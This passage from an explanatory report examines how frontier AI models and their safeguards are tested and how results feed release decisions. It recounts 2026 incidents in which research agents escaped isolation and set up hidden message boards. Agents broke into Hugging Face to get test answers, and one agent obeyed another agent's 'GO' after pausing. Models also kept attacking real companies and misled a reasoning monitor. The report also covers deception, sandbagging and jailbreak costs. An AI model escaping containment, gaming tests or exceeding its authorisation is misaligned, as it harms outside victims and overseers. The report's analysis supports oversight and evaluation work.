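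Some testers measure an attacker's effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimated costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but that doesn't show whether an attacker with $50,000 could find one.

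A developer can estimate the remaining risk from the effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Suppose 200 people a year would misuse a model's chemical knowledge if it were freely available, but only 10 have the skill and patience to spend six hours bypassing the safeguards. The safeguards then cut the number who get through from 200 to 10. But if one of the 10 posts the technique online, the other 190 can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. If fixes take a week and finding a new weakness takes six hours, a determined group could nearly always have a working technique.

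The developer also has to count wrongly blocked requests, because a filter that rejected every chemistry question would pass all these tests but be useless to students and pharmacists.

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Knight, Kritz and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming research has often had the wrong priorities. It recommends that testers concentrate on what real attackers might do, and check a product against clear safety specifications before testing it for abstract social biases or ethical principles. It also recommends more testing of whole systems.

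### The model and the product around it

A finished product usually gives a model a system prompt with standing instructions, tools that let it act, and memory that carries information from one conversation to the next. The product may also have filters, or several agents that work together. This surrounding software can change both test scores and how often the model does something dangerous.

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate of such attacks can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and supporting software. If the model alone attacked infrastructure in 20% of runs, for example, the product might do so in fewer than 0.2%. Testing the product would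 then be a poor guide to what could happen when OpenAI's researchers used the model without those protections, while testing the model alone would greatly overstate the danger from ordinary use of ChatGPT. The wording "can fall" leaves open how large the reduction usually is.

An agent can behave worse when it interacts with other agents. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on the company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some other agents saw the same messages and refused to take part. A test of the first agent on its own might have recorded only the pause, which would have looked like good behaviour.

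Similarly, testers who start a new conversation for every question won't see what happens when a chatbot remembers months of somebody's delusions and treats them as background facts.

Customers and staff may also use the same model in different configurations. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Red-teaming a filter can't reveal where it isn't running, so the developer has to check separately that it runs everywhere the assessment relies on it.

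### Published weights and later updates

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, and can train it further. The developer can't withdraw the published copies if it discovers a problem. Before publishing, it therefore needs to test what the model can do without safeguards and after the kind of further training a capable misuser could afford. Davies reports that models with published weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

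A developer can try to build protection into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this approach was effective and selective in published models that work with proteins, but that the protection did not necessarily survive further training. Testing only the published version would have missed this weakness.

Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a capability out of reach. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Good safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay misuse of a given level of cyber skill by about half a year. Defenders can use that time to repair software.

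A closed model can change after testing too, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two tests. A developer can rewrite a system prompt or connect a new tool in an afternoon. If the developer changes its filters every week and a full safeguard test takes a month, it will never have a full result for the current version. It can rerun a fixed set of attacks after every change and save the full test for larger changes, such as adding a tool that lets the model send e-mail. The fixed set will catch old weaknesses that return, but probably not new ones.

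### Harm before release

Developers give models tools and computer access during training and testing, long before public release, and in 2026 this led to real break-ins.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It gave many of the agents neither internet access nor a way to communicate, but they got both by exploiting a shared internal service, which they used as a message board. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. The people in charge of repairing it didn't know about the message board, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests once the service was working again.

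The agents soon built another message board. From 10 to 13 July they used stolen or exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, mainly to find answers to their test. OpenAI's security alerts flagged unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

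The test contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that couldn't succeed legitimately kept looking for other ways to succeed.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The security company Irregular had built the tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

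In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company but stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

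Anthropic initially thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later concluded that this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had looked better because it stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

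Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had carried the same risk, a developer that examined 3,000 runs would have had an 88% chance of finding nothing. But the risk was concentrated in particular situations. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do to real targets.

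Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Testing that situation could have revealed the problem in a few runs.

### Keeping a dangerous test contained

Testers had removed the usual safeguards in these exercises so that refusals and filters wouldn't hide what the models could do. In the British institute's own incident, they had also deliberately turned on internet access, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). But testers can remove the safeguards that affect a model's score and still contain the model with controls that hardly affect the score, such as a locked network or an alarm that ends the run.

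Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow several rules:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
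- Let the model look for ways out first, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report any success.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State what is out of bounds as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if somebody leaves a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

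A developer needs several of these controls because any one may fail. OpenAI had tested and approved its isolated environment, but the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about.

Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught its three main incidents:

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught these behaviours reliably |
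| Cyber filters from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Checks on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The reviewing monitor failed on Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Developers should therefore test a monitor on cases where the model gives a wrong explanation, as well as cases where it openly describes an attack.

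These results come from incidents that Anthropic already understood. OpenAI similarly estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the estimate may overstate how well they would detect a different kind of attack.

Containment can also make a test less informative about propensity. A sealed network with strict instructions is safer, but a model may more easily recognise it as a test, and clear instructions remove the ambiguity that led to much of Astra's out-of-bounds behaviour. When testers need that ambiguity, they can simulate the internet, as AISI did for its supply-chain test.

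### Testing before internal use

Testing models only when they are about to be released would have missed the model that drove the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. Developers therefore need to do some testing before researchers connect a new model to company systems, and to repeat it as training makes the model more capable.

The first test of a model is already a form of internal use, so the order of the tests matters. A developer can begin with written questions, then give the model simulated tools, and then allow real tools inside a sealed environment. It would let employees use the model on their own files only after reading those results. Until it has evidence to the contrary, it should assume the new model can do at least what its predecessor could.

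Monitoring has to start at the same time. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. For Astra-class models, the rule covers every use with tools. When a very severe alert arrives, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the runs finished. If seven transcripts contain a serious incident and a company reviews a random 1% of all transcripts, it has about a 7% chance of seeing any of the seven. It could still accurately report that it "reviews evaluation transcripts". The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing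 in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

### Releasing in stages and monitoring afterwards

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first and adds more people as evidence accumulates, so testing continues with real tasks.

Releasing a model to a small group first limits the damage from failures that earlier tests were too small to find. Suppose a model fails seriously once in 100,000 requests. A test of 300 requests would almost certainly miss this failure. If the developer first released the model to 1,000 users who each made 30 requests a day, it would expect about one failure every three days. If it started with 100 million such users instead, it would expect 30,000 failures on the first day.

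Real use can also reveal harms that take time or depend on other people. Developers can see whether users become dependent on a chatbot over several months, whether hundreds of accounts are spreading the same propaganda, and what happens when customers connect the model to software that its testers never had. Attackers' techniques change too, so AISI advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly, even if they were strong enough at launch.

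However, the first users may differ from later ones. A group of approved companies probably includes few people who want to make a toxic chemical, so a first month with few problems shows little about misuse by the general public. Monitoring also mostly covers what happens inside the product, so a developer can see that somebody asked about a chemical, but usually not what that person did with the answer. For possible catastrophes, the developer still has to rely on its earlier tests and safeguards.

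A developer can also release a model in stages without learning much. If the developer sets the date of each expansion in advance and no result from one stage could delay the next, releasing the model to some users first does little to protect the rest.

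## Turning results into a release decision

Once a developer has tested its model and safeguards, somebody has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. That decision depends on the test results, but also on who would misuse the model, how much harm they could do, and how much risk the developer is willing to accept.

### From a score to a decision

Developers should do much of the reasoning before anyone runs a test. The developer worried about toxic chemicals might start with its scenario of a lone novice. It then chooses a measurable indicator relevant to that scenario, such as the model's score on a set of chemistry questions, and sets a threshold for it.

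Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each capability threshold with a safeguard threshold. For example, if the model scores 60% or more, getting past its safeguards must take an expert at least 100 hours. A developer that can't meet the safeguard threshold should pause. Developers should also be able to explain why 100 hours would keep the remaining risk below the level they accept.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, gives an example of a measurable threshold. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must protect its weights against theft by most attackers. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR doesn't claim these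 measures would make the risk acceptable, but outsiders could at least check whether a model had reached the threshold. Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached it by May 2026, since it completed all of AISI's longest cyber tasks.

The European Commission's Code also requires a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get round. Suppose a developer's threshold is 60%. The developer might allow 10 points for better prompts, 5 for tools that appear later and 4 for chance, and so act when a model scores 41%. A model that scored 40% would narrowly pass. This margin can absorb modest errors, but it would be far too small if the test was badly run and the model refused half the questions when it could really answer 80% of the full set.

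Developers that sign the Code may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. They also have to explain their decision to the EU's AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

This step is easy to complete as a formality because the Code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", or as a position on a grid, such as "unlikely but high-impact". A developer could choose the words after seeing the results. That would be harder if the developer had written down in advance which results would stop the release.

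### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

A score of 80% on chemistry questions doesn't show how many people want to make a poison, how many would fail anyway, or how many victims a success would claim. For misuse by people who would have tried even without the model, a simple estimate of the extra harm is:

extra deaths a year = people who try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × deaths per success

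The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation and aren't estimates of any real risk.

| Illustrative figures | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| Deaths per success | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Extra deaths a year** | **0.1** | **21** | **2,000** |
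| Extra deaths if safeguards deny help to nine in ten | 0.01 | 2.1 | 200 |

The high estimate is 20,000 times the low one, although all three columns could describe the same model with the same test score. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, because that would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. Still, a developer that accepted one expected death a year would release the protected model only in the low case.

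An uplift study can narrow the estimates in only the two rows about success. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical biology task about 1.4 times as likely. That same relative improvement would add 0.4 percentage points if novices succeeded 1% of the time without help, but 8 points if they succeeded 20% of the time.

Some people who would never have tried alone might also try with the model's help. If this raised the number of attempts in the middle column from 30 to 60, expected successes would rise from 0.09 to 0.6 a year, and extra deaths would be 51 instead of 21.

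A calculation this uncertain can't give a trustworthy total, but it shows which improvements would help whatever the other numbers are. Safeguards that denied help to 99 in 100 attackers, rather than 90, would cut the extra deaths by another factor of ten in every column. The calculation also makes the developer's assumptions visible, so a terrorism specialist can challenge the number of attackers without knowing anything about language models.

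### Ruling out a threshold

Developers often avoid estimating risk by showing that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about a weapon probably can't guide a novice through making one. A low score can therefore rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't show that the model has it, because the real task is harder than the test.

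OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses this logic. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. If the model stays below these scores, the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of leaders, may conclude that the model isn't dangerous in that respect and recommend no further action. If the model exceeds them, the group can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study.

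This works only if the tested skill is necessary for the harm and the testers got the model to show its full ability. Under the framework, testers who suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose should either find a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit for its ability.

Once models saturate the tests, developers can no longer use them to rule anything out. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, reports that Mythos Preview saturated many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgement calls. By then, Anthropic had adopted version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which puts less weight on establishing whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk.

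### Judgement, comparison and precaution

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections.

In its assessment of Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

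For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts tried to get useful help from the model, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis. They found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance too weak to replace rare specialists. Experts can notice weaknesses like these that a question set can't reveal. But their verdict depends on who they are and how well they use the model, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. A developer could make the verdict more informative by having the experts judge several models without knowing which is which, including an old one that everyone agrees is harmless.

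Developers can also survey their own staff, particularly about whether a model could replace an AI researcher. Employees know the model well, but they may be biased because they own shares or know which answer would delay the launch, and they may misjudge how much time the model saves them. If 20 researchers all say it couldn't replace them, their answers aren't 20 independent results, because they have used the same model for similar work.

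A third substitute for a test is comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 hadn't reached the threshold for automating AI research partly because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning is sound if the judgement about Mythos 5 was right. The comparison for Opus 5 is looser. Anthropic rated its alignment risk very low, as it had for Fable 5, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable "overall". But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous thing. Small increases in capability also compound. If a developer releases ten models after the one it originally assessed, each 5% more capable than the last, the tenth is 63% more capable than the original.

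Under a precautionary classification, a developer that can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold acts as if it has. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes an early case. The company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give meaningful help with biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards it had prepared for that level. This approach protects people while the evidence is unclear, but the stronger safeguards wrongly block more requests.

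Precaution is less attractive when the next level would be very expensive or would mean not releasing the model. Anthropic did not apply precaution to CB-2 in the way it had in 2025, although it admitted that the judgement was much less clear. That judgement may still be correct, and Anthropic did put safeguards on the public version, but readers can't tell how much doubt would have changed the classification.

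The threshold's wording changed too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record, CB-2 originally concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since spring 2026, to meet it, a model has had to be capable of replacing world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. It may also describe the danger better, but when the wording changes as models approach the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has been clarified or raised.

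### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

The April 2025 version says that OpenAI must "halt further development" at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

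| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
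| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI based the classification on both test results and expert confirmation. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra exploited two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Experts then confirmed that Astra could find and exploit new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI therefore moved from precaution to a positive finding in under four weeks.

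It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. It also attributes the slowdown to both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold alone may not have caused it.

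OpenAI was writing the standard for safeguards while preparing to release the model that had to meet it. Thresholds are set in advance to avoid this. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards, and the measures were substantial and costly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed isolated test environments, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. The system card adds alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it.

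The standard for release was also vague. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected in 2025 that this phrase, then applied to the High level, would fit any level of danger. In support of its conclusion, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Filters, account checks and monitoring should stop many of those attempts, and OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The published figures don't show how much risk remained with these measures in place, or how much would have been unacceptable.

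### Adding up many hazards

A model can pass every threshold and still pose an unacceptable total risk. Suppose a developer accepts up to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of ten independent hazards. A model just within every limit would have about a 9.6% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a given year. The EU Code requires developers to judge whether both the separate risks and the "overall systemic risk" are acceptable, but it gives no formula for doing so.

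Releasing a model only if it passes every threshold means judging it by its worst category. With the same 1% limit on each hazard, this rule would block a model with a 1.1% risk from one hazard and none from the others. It would allow a model with a 0.9% risk from each of ten hazards, even though the total risk is 8.6%. An important advantage of the rule is that good results on bias can't compensate for bad ones on weapons.

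A single score, such as total expected deaths, would rank those two models correctly. But it needs a common unit for deaths, lost privacy and unfair hiring decisions, and any choice of weights is open to dispute. It could also hide a small chance of an enormous disaster behind many minor improvements.

Another option is a risk budget. If the developer accepts a 1% total risk and lists ten hazards, it could allow 0.1% for each. The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the 1% limit holds even if the hazards are related. But nobody can currently estimate such risks to within a tenth of a percentage point. With a fixed budget, a developer also has an incentive to list fewer hazards, since each one then gets a larger share.

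A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, can include connections that a number leaves out. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments: that the model can't do the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, and that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The third argument offers little assurance against misuse, because the intention comes from the user.

If the same filter protects against chemical, biological and cyber misuse, people assessing each hazard separately might all assume that it works. A safety case for the whole model should cover what happens if one technique defeats the filter in all three areas, and whether anything else would stop all three kinds of attacker. It should also cover hazards that arise only in combination.

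A developer may choose the evidence that supports release, and a well-written case may be persuasive but wrong. For example, Anthropic first explained its models' break-ins by saying that the models had seemed to think they were in a simulation, which was plausible until its researchers tested it. The developer can reduce this danger by paying a second team to write the best case against release and giving both documents to whoever decides. The Code's requirement to describe when the justification would fail also helps. If a developer writes that its argument assumes it can fix any universal jailbreak within a week, later events can show whether that assumption was wrong.

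OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced in November that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A safety case seems the best available way to judge overall risk, provided it includes rough numbers. If a developer can't defend even a tenfold range for the total risk, it has little basis for calling that risk acceptable.

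### Whether results ever stop a release

Testing would look like a formality if its results never delayed a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and showed more deception. The Journal called it a rare case of a major AI company cancelling a release over safety.

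*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI did not cite a capability threshold among its reasons. The comparison with the previous model seems to have mattered more. This test is practical because it doesn't require an estimate of absolute risk, but a new model can be no worse than its predecessor and still be too dangerous.

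This case shows that results can stop a release, but it may not show that they would stop an important one. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a replacement, so shelving a small upgrade probably cost it less than shelving its first Astra model would have. The company has also paused training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, says the September pause lasted 11 days.

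Promises to pause have meanwhile weakened. Anthropic once pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the policy adopted that February dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework similarly lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk and publicly announce the change, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

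The argument for such conditions is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, but every developer can say this about its rivals. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry. A conditional promise is also harder to check, because outsiders would have to know how far ahead the company thinks it is.

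Anthropic has nevertheless held back a model under the weaker policy. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If Anthropic also published the results it needs to see by January, outsiders could check whether it ended the delay because it had achieved them or because the six weeks had passed.

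## Who checks the results, and what is published

A developer that designs, runs and interprets its own tests may miss its own mistakes, and it has a financial interest in releasing the model. An external evaluator can run different tests or check the developer's work. But a developer could tick the box for "independently tested before release" after a month's work by specialists with full access to the model, or after three days of typing questions into it.

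### What an external evaluator needs

Evaluators need time because tests often go wrong at first. Suppose it takes two days to run a set of agent tasks and a third day to read the transcripts and fix problems, such as a broken tool that made the model fail. An evaluator could do this once in four days, or six times in 20 days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

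Evaluators also need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason the developer's own testers do. If they can test only the public product, request limits may leave them with too few trials for a reliable result, and people will already be using the model when the testing starts.

Information from the developer helps an evaluator interpret test results. If a model won't answer a chemistry question, for example, its system prompt may show that the developer told it not to. The developer's own test results can show an outsider which hazards need further examination. Evaluators sometimes get very little of this information. For one assessment, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own.

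Testing models on long agent tasks takes a lot of computing power, which most non-profits would struggle to buy at commercial prices, so developers often provide it free.

Finally, evaluators need to be free to publish what they find. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a result that OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to leave out. After the model's limited release in June 2026, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of safe prompts correctly, so it wasn't blocking many legitimate users.

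### The EU Code and the evaluators' own standard

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must test their models for systemic risks and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. NPR describes outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act as a recommendation, because the firmer commitment is in the voluntary Code.

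The Code also treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. It requires "appropriate" access to the model but does not specify exactly what evaluators should get.

Evaluators have written a standard of their own. AEF-1, from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside tests, and several organisations have adopted it voluntarily. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published the rules it follows to meet it:

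- It asks for versions of the model without filters or refusal training, and its public report states whether its access was insufficient.
- It discloses any funding and accepts none that depends on its results.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation of the evidence.
- It shows developers its report before publication. They can point out confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

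SecureBio has also adopted some rules that go beyond the standard. It keeps some test questions to itself and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it has shared. If a model did much better on the shared questions, those questions might have got into its training data. Developers see only total scores, so they can't train a model to answer the particular questions it got wrong.

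### Four business days for GPT-6 Astra

In a disclosure quoted by NPR, SecureBio said that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four business days (six calendar days). The disclosure noted that under AEF-1, SecureBio's own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The EU Code also treats 20 business days as normal, so SecureBio had a fifth of the normal time.

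Other evaluators have had similar deadlines. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and both Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

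SecureBio had good access to Astra itself. OpenAI provided one version without refusal training and two with safeguards, and turned off its filters for the capability tests. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge, refusals and performance on agent tasks, and also examined the model by hand.

Astra scored surprisingly low on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It scored 61.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. Astra may really be weaker in this area, or a setting that suited Sol may have suited Astra badly. With 20 days, an evaluator could have tried several other settings to find out.

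OpenAI's system card reports SecureBio's scores and the versions it tested, but its account of that work doesn't mention how long SecureBio had. The card does state that UK AISI had limited time for its study of whether people can monitor Astra's reasoning, and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. Readers of the card can therefore tell that AISI's findings are provisional, but they would have to find SecureBio's separate disclosure to learn the same about its findings.

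This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code, because the 20-day standard applies only to most evaluations, and regulators might also consider OpenAI's own tests and those of other evaluators. But a developer whose outside evaluators all have less than a week would have to explain why so many of its tests are exceptions.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that developers and evaluators can describe their arrangements in the same terms. Each level includes everything in the one before.

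| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning; use versions without refusal training; switch filters on and off | System prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Train the model further; see the probability of each word it might produce; see how filters respond | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests; more of the product's settings | At least 20 business days |
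| AL3 | Read and change the model's internal numbers; examine the filters directly | Full internal test reports and transcripts; contents of training data; staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, an evaluator can see how the model responds to the prompts it tries. AL2 lets the evaluator measure some rare behaviours much faster. If a model begins a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities may spot the risk after a single attempt. Further training can also bring out abilities that refusal training has hidden, which is particularly important if customers can train the model themselves.

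AL3 access helps when a model's behaviour may be misleading, because evaluators can search the model's internal numbers for signs that it is underperforming on purpose or has recognised a test. Researchers have found this kind of access very useful on models with published weights, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant new capabilities, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results. They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the Code, with AL1 as the minimum. SecureBio's work on Astra met much of AL1's standard for access to the model but fell far short of its standard for time. The levels are only a proposal. Charnock and colleagues had to rely on public information about the access evaluators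 get, and they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

More time can't fully replace deeper access, because an evaluator could question a model for months without noticing a hidden behaviour that would be visible in its internal numbers. Deeper access is also of little use without time to analyse what it reveals.

### Why developers limit access

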